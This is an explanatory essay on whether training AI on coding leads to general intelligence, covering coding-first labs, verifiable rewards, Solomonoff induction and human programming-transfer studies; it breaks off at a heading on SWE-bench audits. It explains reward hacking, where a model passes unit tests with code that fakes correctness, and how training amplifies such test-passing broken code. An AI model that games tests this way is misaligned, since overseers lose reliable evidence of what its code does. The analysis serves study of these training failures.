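# Coding as a Route to General Intelligence

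## What the coding-first labs claim

Coding as a route to general intelligence is a strategy in which a company first trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model to do the work of a software engineer, then tries to extend that model, or the methods behind it, to all other intellectual work. The goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, although companies set the threshold differently. The three start-ups that have committed to the strategy most openly are Poolside, Reflection AI and Magic. They are coding-first labs, meaning that they train their own models and chose software engineering as their first step towards AGI.

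Poolside's founders, Jason Warner and Eiso Kant, make the claim most directly. In *Poolside's journey to AGI*, a statement of the company's aims, they write, "We believe the fastest path to AGI is by mastering software development." By this they mean long projects with many dependent steps, not short snippets of code. They reason that anyone who builds a large software system needs a model of the world and has to reason, plan and weigh alternatives. Those abilities make up much of human intelligence, they argue, so a machine that masters software will have acquired them too. The argument depends on that last inference, which Warner and Kant believe but do not demonstrate. A job can require broad intelligence from a person and still be done by a machine that has only part of it.

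### Three companies, three plans

Poolside's plan has three steps: build the most capable AI for helping developers write software, then let anyone build software with the AI leading and the person assisting, and finally generalise these abilities to all other fields. Nearly all the detail concerns the first step, and the third gets one line. The first milestone was to beat general-purpose models at coding by a clear margin, using a model devoted entirely to software. That model would improve by completing millions of tasks in tens of thousands of real projects.

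Poolside's founders told Bronsdon (2025), in *First Code, Then AGI*, that their models start out general, able to plan a trip to London or write a poem, and that the company begins to bias them heavily towards software about a third of the way through training. They said that changing a couple of settings would produce a much more general-purpose model, but that they have to choose where to use limited computing power. Their choice to specialise therefore seems to rest more on that limit than on a theory of intelligence. The early general training also makes it harder to test the theory that coding leads to general intelligence. If such a model later reasons well about medicine, the general text in the first third of its training may be the reason.

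The company's reasons have shifted as well. Kant and Warner (2026), in *Introducing Laguna XS.2 and Laguna M.1*, announced Poolside's first public models in April 2026. In a longer technical post, *Laguna XS.2 and M.1*, the company still held that the path to more capable agents runs through coding. An agent is a model that works through a computer in many steps, and most agents today choose from a fixed set of actions that a programmer has defined in advance. An agent that writes and runs its own programs can combine actions, do several things in parallel and build a small system for the task. The founders' earlier argument was about what a model learns from coding, whereas this one is about what a model can do by writing code, so it could be right even if coding taught the model nothing else.

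In *A Path to Superintelligence*, a statement dated 7 March 2025, Reflection AI proposed to build a superintelligent autonomous coding system and then use the same blueprint for all other work on computers. The team's past work explains some of its confidence. Co-founder Ioannis Antonoglou helped create AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that surpassed the human world champion at the board game Go in 2016, and colleagues worked on language models such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

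The statement contains two promises. One is that the abilities a coding system needs, such as advanced reasoning and iterative self-improvement, carry over to other computer tasks. The other, implied by the word "blueprint", is that the engineers can repeat their method in the next field. If a lab has to build new training tasks and new ways of scoring them for every field it enters, it has a good method, but its staff are doing the generalising, not its model. In October 2025, seven months after the statement, Reflection announced that it had reached its coding milestone and was moving on. Dataconomy quoted it as bringing "these methods" to general agentic reasoning, which fits the second promise better. The company unveiled its first model, Beam, a year later. In *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*, Capelouto and Gold (2026) presented Beam as an option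 for companies and governments that will not or cannot use Chinese models.

Magic relies on a different mechanism. Its job advertisement *Research Engineer* says the company's mission is to build safe AGI, and that the most promising path is to automate AI research and code generation, both to improve models and to solve alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). Magic's chief executive, Eric Steinberger, explained the reasoning on a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, in the episode *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic's Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*. He argued that a great software engineer should be able to do everyone's job at Magic, which is to build AI. A model that good could therefore take over the company's research and improve its successors without waiting for scarce human experts. Steinberger called such a model the "minimum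 viable AGI" because it then creates everything else. He saw no point, for AGI purposes, in training a video generator like OpenAI's Sora if models will soon be able to program themselves.

On this plan, the coding model only has to be good at making the next model, not at law or biology. Steinberger thought the last big obstacle was probably reliability over long tasks in any domain, not just coding. His remedy was to let a model use up to a million times the usual computation on the few words where careful thought matters most.

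### How a model learns from a test

All of these plans depend on a particular way of training language models, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model receives a stretch of text or code and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make a better guess more likely. Poolside pre-trained Laguna M.1, which has 225 billion parameters, on 30 trillion tokens. The model learns a good deal of grammar, facts and programming conventions because they all help with prediction.

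But pre-training has limits. In *poolside's journey to AGI*, an essay with the same title as the founders' statement, Wang, Zinov and colleagues point out that the web mostly holds finished code and knowledge, without the thinking that led to them. The supply of difficult, high-quality text is also finite.

The labs propose using reinforcement learning (RL) to overcome both limits. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Scoring an essay or a piece of advice is difficult because a person or another model has to judge it. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check instead. In software, that check is usually a unit test, a small program that runs a piece of code on known inputs and compares the results with the right answers.

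Suppose a model must write a function that returns whether a given year is a leap year. The tests check 2024 (yes), 1900 (no) and 2000 (yes). The model writes eight versions. Five treat every year divisible by four as a leap year and fail on 1900. Three handle century years correctly and pass. Each passing version earns 1 and each failing version 0. In one common scheme, the training program then subtracts the group's average, here 3/8, so a passing version counts as +0.625 and a failing one as −0.375. It adjusts the model's parameters to make passing code more likely and failing code less likely. No person has to read the code, but a version that returned "yes" for every year except 1900 would also have earned 1. Earning the reward without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

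Real training tasks are far longer. In Poolside's setup, a coding agent works on a realistic engineering task in a sealed-off container. It reads files, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again. Other parts of the system score and filter the records of these attempts, and the training program uses them to update the model, which then works on new tasks while training continues. Wang and colleagues put the number of coding environments in the millions, across Python, Rust, Java, Go and other languages. Execution feedback is the output, errors and test results that come from running a program. In *RL for Autonomous Coding*, a talk for Reflection AI, Chowdhery (2025) said this feedback is what makes coding unusually useful for scaling AI, and that the difficulty is turning occasional correct answers into reliable behaviour across a whole engineering workflow.

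Gains in coding extend beyond software only through transfer, which is improvement on tasks that were not part of the training. Near transfer is improvement on similar tasks, as when practice in Python makes a model better at Rust. Far transfer is improvement on very different tasks, as it would be if practice at fixing bugs made a model better at planning a drug trial. A coding-first lab needs either far transfer or a way to do without it. Magic's plan and Poolside's 2026 argument are both attempts to do without it.

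### Liang and Amodei on checkable tasks

Two heads of labs with broader programmes hold related but more guarded views. One is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek. In a July 2024 interview, published in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he named three bets on the way to AGI: mathematics and code, then multimodality (models that handle images and other inputs besides text), then natural language itself. He called mathematics and code "natural AGI testing grounds, somewhat like Go", because they were closed systems with checkable answers, in which a machine could teach itself to a high level. He added that AGI might also require contact with the real human world, and that even within DeepSeek there was no agreed roadmap.

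The comparison with Go also gives a reason to doubt that coding leads to general intelligence. Go had a perfect reward signal, and RL on it produced a system that played better than any human but could do nothing else. Reflection AI itself lists AlphaGo among its team's "narrow" systems. Anyone who relies on the comparison therefore needs to explain why code would be different. One possible explanation, from Steinberger's conversation with Sequoia Capital, is that RL has long worked in restricted domains, language models already work in a general one, and combining them might keep the strengths of both. This is a reasonable hope, but the generality would then come from the language model, and so from pre-training on all sorts of text.

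Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he was 90% confident of reaching what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center within ten years. He expected end-to-end coding to take one or two years. Part of his remaining 10% doubt was about wars and corporate turmoil. The rest seems to have been about tasks that are hard to verify, and his examples were planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and writing a novel. He was almost certain that models would manage these too because, he said, they already generalise substantially from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. He gave no figures for this generalisation in the exchange.

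Patel asked why Amodei dwelt on verification at all if the models really generalise, since people become good at both verifiable and unverifiable tasks. Amodei described a partial failure in which models can do every verifiable task and many of their skills carry over to unverifiable ones, but they never fully master the latter. Patel objected that even software engineering might not be automated in that case, because parts of the job have no test. Amodei thought that grand strategy memos were the company's job rather than the engineer's, but he agreed that design documents are part of the engineer's work. Software engineering is therefore only partly verifiable, and a model that could do only the verifiable part would fall short of the coding-first labs' own first step.

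Amodei's case for generalisation also supports the coding-first plan less than it seems to. He drew it from the history of pre-training. OpenAI trained GPT-1, an early language model, on a narrow body of literary text, and it did not generalise well to other kinds of writing. General abilities appeared only with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad scrape of the web. It could, for example, roughly continue a list of house sizes and prices by working out the relation between them. Amodei thought RL was broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. If generalisation comes from breadth, RL on code alone might generalise poorly, as GPT-1 did. A defender of the plan can answer that software is itself very broad, with programs for banks, telescopes and hospitals. Experiments can settle how broad it is for a model in training.

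### What each lab would count as success

Reflection AI has one of the narrower goals, though it calls that goal superintelligence, a word that usually suggests a system far beyond any person. It uses the word to mean an autonomous system that will do most cognitive work on a computer and discover better ways of doing it. That excludes surgery, plumbing and laboratory bench work. Warner and Kant want machines that can do most economically valuable work, much of which is not done on a computer.

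When Kant gives a date, though, he narrows the goal. In a 2025 talk written up by Air Street Press, he predicted human-level ability across most knowledge work done behind a screen within 36 months, or by some point in 2028. According to that write-up, Poolside is building agents for long and complex reasoning in digital environments, and is not trying to imitate people with eyes, ears and limbs. Wang and colleagues try to extend the case from screen work to the rest of the economy. They argue that language is the densest summary of the world that people possess, so a model that already understands it should need comparatively little extra data to link images to captions or action plans to motor commands. That may be right, but a lab with no special interest in software could make the same argument, because it is about language rather than code.

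Magic has the narrowest working standard, a model that can do everyone's job at Magic. Because the labs' goals differ, the same evidence can matter for one lab and not for another. A long delay in robotics would set back Poolside's wider ambition but would not affect Reflection's goal. A model that could run an AI lab very well but could not do an accountant's job would meet Magic's standard but not Reflection's.

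### Five statements inside the claim

The claim that coding is the shortest path to AGI combines five statements, any of which could be false while others are true. Poolside's founding argument fails if coding skill does not transfer to other tasks. Magic's argument does not depend on that transfer, but it fails if better coding does not speed up AI research.

The labs' argument starts from the claim that code provides a cheap and trustworthy reward. Wang and colleagues even say that compilers and tests give models constant feedback on whether they are right or wrong. The claim would be weaker if reviewers often found that software that passes its tests is broken, insecure or unusable, or if models hacked their rewards more as training went on. It also depends on how much good tests cost to build and maintain. Before publishing its benchmark scores in April 2026 (a benchmark is a fixed set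 of tasks with a scoring rule), Poolside had to patch some of the tasks and their checkers, for instance because outside servers limited how often the checkers could download components. The repairs were minor, but they show that automatic checks also need maintenance.

The labs also claim transfer, meaning that skill learned on code improves performance elsewhere. A direct test would give one copy of a model extra training on code and another copy an equal amount of training on something else, then compare them on tasks remote from software. If the code-trained copy did no better, or did worse, that would count against the claim. The general abilities of a finished coding model are weak evidence by themselves, because pre-training on general text could explain them. Poolside's own work on training data gives slight reason to doubt transfer. The team trained batches of about 60 trial models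 on different mixtures of text and measured which ingredients went with which abilities. Coding performance came mainly from curated and synthetic code, mathematical performance came mainly from varied mathematical web pages, and scientific knowledge went with academic and educational text. General web text tended to hurt coding. These results look more like several skills that depend on different data than one general faculty, though they concern pre-training and don't directly show what RL does.

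A model could also do other work by writing programs, even if learning to code had not improved its general reasoning. For example, it could reconcile a year of invoices by writing and running a script. This argument would be much weaker if agents that can write programs did no better on office or scientific tasks than agents with a fixed set of tools. It would be nearly as weak if the program-writing agents failed mostly because they misjudged what the task required, since writing better programs would not fix that.

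Magic's argument depends on coding skill speeding up AI research. Evidence against it would be a lab where models write almost all the code but progress is no faster, because computing power, slow experiments or the choice of ideas limits it. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of any speedup. Patel remarked that compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, already write all the lines in one sense. Amodei agreed that writing even 90% of the lines is a very weak criterion compared with completing 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish.

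The remaining claim is that this route is shorter than the alternatives. It is the hardest to test because it is a comparison. Even if code provides a good reward, transfers widely and speeds up research, a lab that trained on everything from the start might still reach general intelligence first. That outcome would count against the coding-first labs, and so would general-purpose models that beat the specialists at coding. Poolside set out to surpass general-purpose models, and the scores in its *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) are mixed. The model, released in July, is well behind the leaders on three coding tests; on one of them, DeepSWE, it solved 40.4% of the tasks against 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On two others it has the highest score in Poolside's comparison table, but the table has no figure for Claude Fable 5 on either. Laguna S 2.1 is a small model from a small lab,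 however, so the gap could be due to a lack of money rather than a wrong theory. Steinberger told Sequoia Capital that Magic was betting on AGI costing much less than $100 billion; if it does cost that much, he said, Magic will not have the money.

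## Arguments in principle, and what human programmers show

Some of the dispute over coding as a route to general intelligence is theoretical and concerns what programs can express, what makes a task easy to learn by trial and error, and what a programmer has to know. For four decades, psychologists have also studied people who learn to program, and their results are relevant to Poolside's belief that software development draws on much of human intelligence.

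### Every procedure has a program

The broadest argument for coding as a route to general intelligence comes from the theory of computation. Its first premise, the Church-Turing thesis, is that a computer program can express any procedure that someone could carry out by following exact rules. Its second is that thinking is such a procedure, or that such a procedure can imitate it well enough. If both are true, some program could do the work of a lawyer or a biologist. A machine that could write any program could write that one, so the ability to code would include every other intellectual skill.

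Most computer scientists accept the first premise and many accept the second. But the last step wrongly treats three claims as one: that a program exists, that a learner can find it, and that someone can specify what it should do.

Showing that a good solution exists among all the possible ones does little to help find it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary Library of Babel, which holds every possible 410-page book. A short program can print the whole library, including an excellent guide to treating kidney disease. But the library also holds a vast number of guides that differ from it by a sentence and would kill the patient, and directions to the right book would be about as long as the book itself. The theorems that neural networks can approximate any function have much the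 same limitation. The paper notes that histograms can also approximate any function, so this property doesn't explain why neural networks learn so well, although people often cite the theorems for that purpose.

Finding the right program is harder because observations alone never determine which one it is. In an example also taken from Ebtekar and colleagues, an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit these three observations, and each possible answer for 0 comes from exactly one in nineteen of them. Most people would guess that the rule turns 0 into 0, but one rule that fits takes the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19, and it turns 0 into 9.

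A learner that considers all the rules equally likely can do no better than chance on 0. This is a simple case of a No Free Lunch theorem. To do better, the learner has to start by favouring some rules over others. This preference is called its inductive bias. Past experience cannot be the ultimate source of that bias, because working out which biases succeed is itself a learning problem, and the same theorem applies to it.

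In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a bias that was meant to be as general as possible: consider every program, but favour the short ones. In the notation of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), a sequence of bits x gets the weight

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is a computer that can run any program, the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. The predicted probability of a given next bit is the weight of the sequence with that bit added, divided by the weight of the sequence so far.

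Suppose the sequence so far is 01010101 and only two programs fit it. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 18 bits long and prints 01 four times, then 1s forever. The shorter program gets 2⁸ = 256 times the weight, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 256/257, or about 99.6%.

The method guarantees a limit on how much worse it can do than any predictor in its mixture. A predictor's loss is the sum, over the sequence, of the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to each bit that occurred. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the short proof for weighted mixtures of predictors in general. If a predictor has weight w in the mixture, the mixture gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the predictor gives it. The mixture's total loss can therefore exceed the predictor's by at most −log₂ w. For a predictor with a weight of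 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, that is 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, however long the sequence is.

No computer can run this method, because some programs in the sum will never print another bit and there is no general way to tell which. A diagonal argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that no computer, however fast, can run any predictor that eventually learns to predict every computable pattern. If one could, a second program could run the predictor at each step and output whichever bit the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. That output is a computable pattern, since a program produced it, but the predictor never learns to predict it, which contradicts the assumption.

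Putnam's argument isn't a special problem for AI, because it also applies to people if brains are computers. But it does mean that a system that writes in a universal language isn't necessarily a universal problem-solver. Code can express any procedure, but anything that writes code will be good at finding some procedures and bad at finding others. Which ones it is good at finding depends on its bias, which in turn depends on its design and training.

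Researchers disagree about how much Solomonoff's ideal method explains. Ebtekar and colleagues think there is evidence that the leading AI systems roughly approximate it. Sterkenburg replies that this description conveys almost no information, because any learning method a computer can run counts as an approximation under some choice of reference computer and time limit. He thinks it is more useful to ask what bias a given system has and which kinds of data suit it.

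Sterkenburg's objection seems right for the coding question, and *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) helps to show why. It describes training a model on the outputs of randomly generated programs, and proves that the data approach Solomonoff's distribution in the limit. If code mattered because of its universality, data like these would be the natural curriculum. The coding-first labs instead train on software that people wanted, along with its comments, tests and bug reports. That material is probably better, but because it records what people were trying to do.

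Programming skill also cannot supply information that a learner has no way to reach. To answer the objection that a program's length depends on the programming language, Ebtekar and colleagues measure length relative to everything a learner can already reach. In their example, an AI program working at a command line can load an installed software library with a short command, but no command can fetch next year's share prices. They prove that, apart from a fixed constant, another predictor can beat their ideal one only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data that the learner lacks. A coding agent could write an excellent program for forecasting demand for a new drug and still not know what doctors think of the drug.

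Someone also has to say what the program should do. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) repeat the mathematician John von Neumann's offer to build a machine for any task if someone would "tell me precisely what it is that a machine cannot do". They concede that this is not quite correct. For example, no machine can decide in every case whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, even though the task is precise. For most professional work, though, the difficulty is specifying the task precisely. Nobody can write down in advance what makes a divorce settlement fair or a lesson good.

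### Checking is easier than producing

Machine learning relaxes von Neumann's condition. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argues in *Verifiability* (2025) that hand-written software automates work that people can specify step by step, such as typing and bookkeeping. With a neural network, people supply only an objective, and training searches for a program that meets it. Karpathy therefore expects automation to come first to tasks that a model can practise. To practise, the model must be able to start again from scratch, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic score for each one.

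Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from the related observation that checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. Solving a Sudoku takes a while, for example, but checking a completed grid is quick. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task suits training best if everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than just marked right or wrong.

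A function that sorts a list of numbers meets all of these conditions. A program can check it by confirming that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before, and that the output contains exactly the numbers that went in. This takes a fraction of a second for a list of a thousand numbers, and the program can test the function on thousands of random lists. The share of lists sorted correctly gives a graded score, and running time distinguishes between correct functions. The check doesn't depend on how the function works, so an unfamiliar method gets full marks if it sorts correctly.

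Writing a good novel meets hardly any of these requirements. Critics disagree about what makes a novel good. At 250 words a minute, a reader needs almost seven hours for a book of 100,000 words, so in the training scheme that compares eight attempts at the same task, a single adjustment of the model would take more than 50 hours of reading. Sales figures are easy to count but depend heavily on marketing and luck. Karpathy's requirement of a fresh start is also a problem, because the model can begin a new draft but a reader cannot read the same story for the first time twice. A lab can have another model do the judging, which is fast and cheap, but training then favours whatever that model rates highly.

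These considerations explain well why AI labs made quick progress on code, but they leave two gaps in the argument that coding is the route to general intelligence. First, mastering tasks whose answers can be checked doesn't imply mastering other tasks, which is the question of transfer. Second, code is only one checkable subject among many. Karpathy's list of fast-moving areas includes mathematics as well as code, along with anything that resembles a puzzle with a correct answer, and even maximising the time people spend watching videos. Wei's examples include crosswords and competition mathematics, and Liang of DeepSeek named both mathematics and code. A lab that focused on mathematics first could therefore make the same argument, and so could one that trained its models on thousands of different games.

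Code might stand out because it is commercially valuable, because many existing projects already come with tests, or because programs can do other work. These are real advantages, but none follows from code being easy to check.

Code is not always easy to check, either. Wei's example is data-processing programs, where following someone else's code and confirming that it works can take as long as writing it. A coding problem is easy to check when it has a good set of test cases, which someone has to prepare in advance. Wei also says that any layperson can quickly see whether a website like Instagram works. A layperson can see whether posting a photograph works, but not whether the site leaks passwords. Tests can miss such flaws too.

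Wei's evidence for his law is that most popular AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But he also observes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would have difficulty becoming popular. Researchers have therefore seldom measured progress on hard-to-verify tasks, so benchmark results cannot show how much more slowly AI improved at them. Progress may also be uneven because labs choose what to train on. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a commentary on one of his 2026 talks, Karpathy linked the jump in chess skill between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to what went into the training. If he is right, models may be good at code partly because labs wanted them to be.

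AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei uses as an example, shows that a system can succeed at verifiable tasks without being general. It proposes solutions to a problem, scores them and improves on the best, for instance to find the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven smaller ones. Wei points out that such a system can be fitted to a single problem, because solving an important open problem is valuable even if the system learns nothing it can use elsewhere. He expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI far better at verifiable tasks than at others. Karpathy thinks that AI has to improve at unverifiable tasks through generalisation ("fingers crossed") or through weaker means such as imitation. Neither essay gives much support to the idea that skill at coding will generalise by itself.

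### Does software require a model of the world?

Poolside's founding argument is that building large software requires a model of the world and the ability to plan. Warner and Kant list many technical beliefs as strong but weakly held, to be settled by results, but they do not include this one.

How much a programmer needs to know about the world depends on who wrote the specification. For a hospital appointment system, someone who knows hospitals might specify that patients who need an interpreter get an extra fifteen minutes, that patients who must fast don't get late afternoon slots, and that letters from the sexual health clinic go out in plain envelopes. Writing these rules requires a world model that covers language, hunger and embarrassment. A programmer can implement them without understanding any of that, and a test can check every rule.

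Now suppose the programmer is only asked to "sort out the appointments". The job then calls for the broad understanding that Warner and Kant describe. But the reward is no longer easy to compute, because no test in the project can reveal a missing rule that nobody thought of. The omission comes to light months later, when a patient complains that their family opened the letter. The coding-first plan needs software to teach a machine broadly about how the world works and also to be something a machine can mark automatically, but the parts of the job that best meet one of these needs tend to meet the other badly.

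Warner and Kant have a fair answer. No specification is complete, so even with a detailed one, an engineer has to guess what people meant. Tests can reward good guesses indirectly, because a design based on a misunderstanding of the system's purpose will often fail later. Some of the planning is also hard no matter who writes the specification. For example, an engineer who moves a bank's records to a new database has to work out which changes depend on which, and what to do if one fails halfway.

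But that kind of planning happens in an unusually forgiving environment. An agent can read every line of a program, run it, undo a mistake and try again. A doctor planning a drug trial cannot observe everything in a patient's body or restore it to an earlier state. A model trained on software would certainly learn to plan, but its planning might rely on having full information and being able to retry easily.

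Patel suggested to Amodei that a codebase acts as an external memory, because it already contains much of what a new engineer would need months to absorb. He did not know how many other jobs have anything like it. His own video editors, by contrast, spend months learning his tastes and those of his audience. Amodei took the codebase as evidence for his side, arguing that a model that reads it gets in one sitting what takes a person half a year. Both may be right. Reading can replace much of the experience where people have written down the relevant knowledge. Software is unusually well documented in this way, so it is a poor guide to fields where less is written down.

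### Sutton's objection and Amodei's reply

Another objection applies to all training on purpose-built tasks, including coding. It goes back to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that AI systems designed around people's ideas of how their own minds work eventually lose to general methods that can use more computing power. Patel, who had interviewed Sutton the year before, put a version of the objection to Amodei, noting that his paraphrase might not match Sutton's own view. On this view, people learn to use Excel or a web browser without billions of dollars' worth of data and a custom-made training environment for each skill, and anything with the core of human learning ability would do the same. Since the labs keep building such environments, the objection goes, their models presumably lack that core, and the labs are scaling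 up the wrong thing.

Amodei says he agrees with the bitter lesson and wrote down much the same idea in 2017, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It held that clever techniques matter far less than a handful of basic ingredients, including a broad distribution of data. He told Patel that labs use the environments to train a model on many tasks so that it can handle ones it has never seen, rather than to teach it Excel, then Slack, then the next program. He compared the environments to the varied web text that made GPT-2 generalise where GPT-1 had not.

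Pre-training is a real precedent, but breadth is harder to achieve in reinforcement learning. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next word, and every web page already contains the right answers, so covering many subjects took almost no extra work. In reinforcement learning, someone has to build each environment and devise a way to score it, and for much of human work nobody knows how. A lab can therefore collect as much text as GPT-2 was trained on much more easily than it can build a comparable breadth of scored tasks. Code helps because software is used in so many fields, but its tests measure only whether the program works.

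Amodei granted that it is a puzzle why models need trillions of words when a person hears or reads only a tiny fraction of that. His tentative explanation was that evolution built much of what people know into the brain, whereas a language model starts as random numbers. Training may therefore fall between evolution and a human education, and what a model picks up while reading a long prompt may be closer to learning on the job. Karpathy had a similar answer to Sutton. In an interview with Patel that *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026) quotes, he doubted that a single algorithm could learn everything from the internet, and said that this was "certainly not what animals do", because they have "this outer loop of evolution".

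The mathematics of learning supports them on this point. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures whose genes fix their response to each possible input. Each day, a test kills those that respond wrongly. If the first generation contains every possible set of responses in equal numbers, the survivors of three days of testing do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection produces something useful only if the starting population already leans towards some patterns. So every learner gets a head start from somewhere, and it's unfair to demand that a machine do without one.

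The comparison with evolution is also encouraging for a coding-first lab. People evolved to find food, raise children and get along with their neighbours, yet they can learn to use spreadsheets. So it does seem possible for training in one set of environments to produce a learner that copes with very different ones. But such a learner should need few examples of each new skill. Patel pressed Amodei on roughly this point, asking why companies are teaching models to use Slack if models can already learn quickly from what is in front of them. Amodei said that he could speak only for Anthropic, and repeated that the aim was generalisation. The objection still stands, but it can be tested. If coding does build a general learner, a model should need less training for each new office tool as its coding improves.

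### What human programmers show

If software development draws on as much of human intelligence as Warner and Kant believe, learning to program ought to make people better at thinking in general. Educators have hoped for this since they first put computers in classrooms. In the 1980s Roy Pea and Midian Kurland, psychologists at Bank Street College of Education in New York, tested the idea with children who spent a school year learning Logo, a programming language for beginners. When the children then planned the quickest way to do a set of classroom chores, they did no better than children of the same age who had not learned to program. Good programmers do tend to be good at mathematics, but Pea and Kurland warned that this may be because pupils who are already good at mathematics take to programming.

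Later studies looked more encouraging at first sight. A 2019 meta-analysis by Ronny Scherer, Fazilat Siddiq and Bárbara Sánchez Viveros pooled the results of 105 studies with 9,139 participants, mainly schoolchildren, whose programming courses lasted 25 hours on average. They measured each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. The effect was 0.75 for near transfer, by which they meant gains in programming skill itself, and 0.47 for far transfer, to skills outside programming. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 puts the average pupil who learned to program ahead of about 68% of those who did not.

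The far-transfer effect was 0.64 when the control group had no special lessons, but only 0.15 when it had some alternative instruction. An effect of 0.15 would put the average pupil who learned programming ahead of only about 56% of the control group. Any extra teaching that makes pupils think might therefore produce some of the apparent benefit of programming. The lower number is also more relevant to the coding-first labs, since they claim that effort spent on code does more good than the same effort spent elsewhere. Other pooled studies found overall effects of 0.34 for both chess lessons and video games, so programming is not uniquely beneficial for schoolchildren either.

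The gains were also uneven, largest in creative thinking (0.73) and mathematics (0.57), smaller in reasoning (0.37), and absent in literacy (−0.02). The mathematics result needs some care, because several studies taught children to draw shapes in Logo and then tested them on geometry. Published studies reported larger far-transfer effects than unpublished or informally published ones (0.58 against 0.43), and removing a few extreme results lowered the overall figure to 0.39. The remaining benefit is modest and mostly in skills that resemble programming.

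Researchers have also used brain imaging to investigate which existing abilities programmers use. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) scanned 24 adults reading short programs in Python and 19 reading ScratchJr, a picture-based language for young children. Participants had to predict what each program would do. On other trials, they solved the same kind of problem written in ordinary sentences, so the researchers could separate reading code from the thinking the problem required.

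Code in both Python and ScratchJr strongly activated the multiple demand system, a network in the front and upper parts of both halves of the brain that people use for many kinds of difficult task. It activated this network more than the matching sentences did. The brain's language system responded only weakly to Python, and it responded no more to ScratchJr than to a list of meaningless words. The researchers found no region of the multiple demand system that specialised in code.

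Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, reached a compatible result with 15 programmers with at least five years' experience. The brain network these programmers used for code overlapped with the one for formal logic and, to a lesser extent, the one for mathematics, but was distinct from the language network.

Warner and Kant could cite both experiments, since reading code evidently uses general-purpose brain regions. But practising a task that uses a general ability does not necessarily create or improve that ability. Ivanova and colleagues located the same regions in each participant with a task that also uses them heavily, memorising the positions of squares on a grid, and no one proposes that task as a path to general intelligence. The scans also covered short snippets, whereas the case for software as an education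 rests on large systems.

Results on people are weak evidence about models. A twelve-year-old who starts Logo already has language, common sense and a working multiple demand system, so a 25-hour course can only refine existing abilities. A model starts pre-training with random weights, and code may help form its general abilities in the first place. Small effects in classrooms therefore don't rule out large ones in models. Large classroom effects wouldn't have given the labs much reassurance either, because a child may apply a lesson from Logo elsewhere by using general intelligence that the model does not yet have.

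Learning to program did not make the schoolchildren worse at reading, but training a model heavily on code may damage abilities it already had, because the training adjusts largely the same numbers that the model uses for everything else.

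## How well tests measure good software

The coding-first plan depends on how well tests separate good software from bad, because tests supply most of the reward. Tests can pass broken code (a false pass) or reject code that works (a false failure).

Even when tests are equally accurate, passing them is weaker evidence that code is right on a harder task. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task and gets 20 right. The tests pass all 20, but they also pass 10% of the 80 wrong attempts, which is 8. So 20 of the 28 passing attempts, or about 71%, are right. On a harder task, where only 2 attempts in 100 are right, equally accurate tests pass those 2 and about 10 of the 98 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the passing attempts are right.

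The training program has only the test results to work with, so it makes the 8 faulty attempts more likely in the same way as the 20 good ones. In an idealised case, training multiplies the chance of every passing attempt by the same factor, so the ratio of 20 to 8 never changes. By the time all attempts pass, correct code has grown from 20% of attempts to 71%, which is a large improvement, but broken code that passes its tests has also grown, from 8% to 29%. Further training on the same tests will not reduce that share, because every attempt already passes.

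Real training is more complicated, because an adjustment for one task also affects others. A habit that earns rewards on many tasks will spread, whether it is careful engineering or a shortcut that satisfies tests in general. Shortcuts have an advantage on tasks the model cannot yet do, because only shortcuts earn rewards there. Better tests help a great deal. If they passed only 1% of wrong attempts in the first example, 96% of the passing attempts would be right. The labs' premise therefore depends on how often real tests give the wrong result.

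### Audits of SWE-bench

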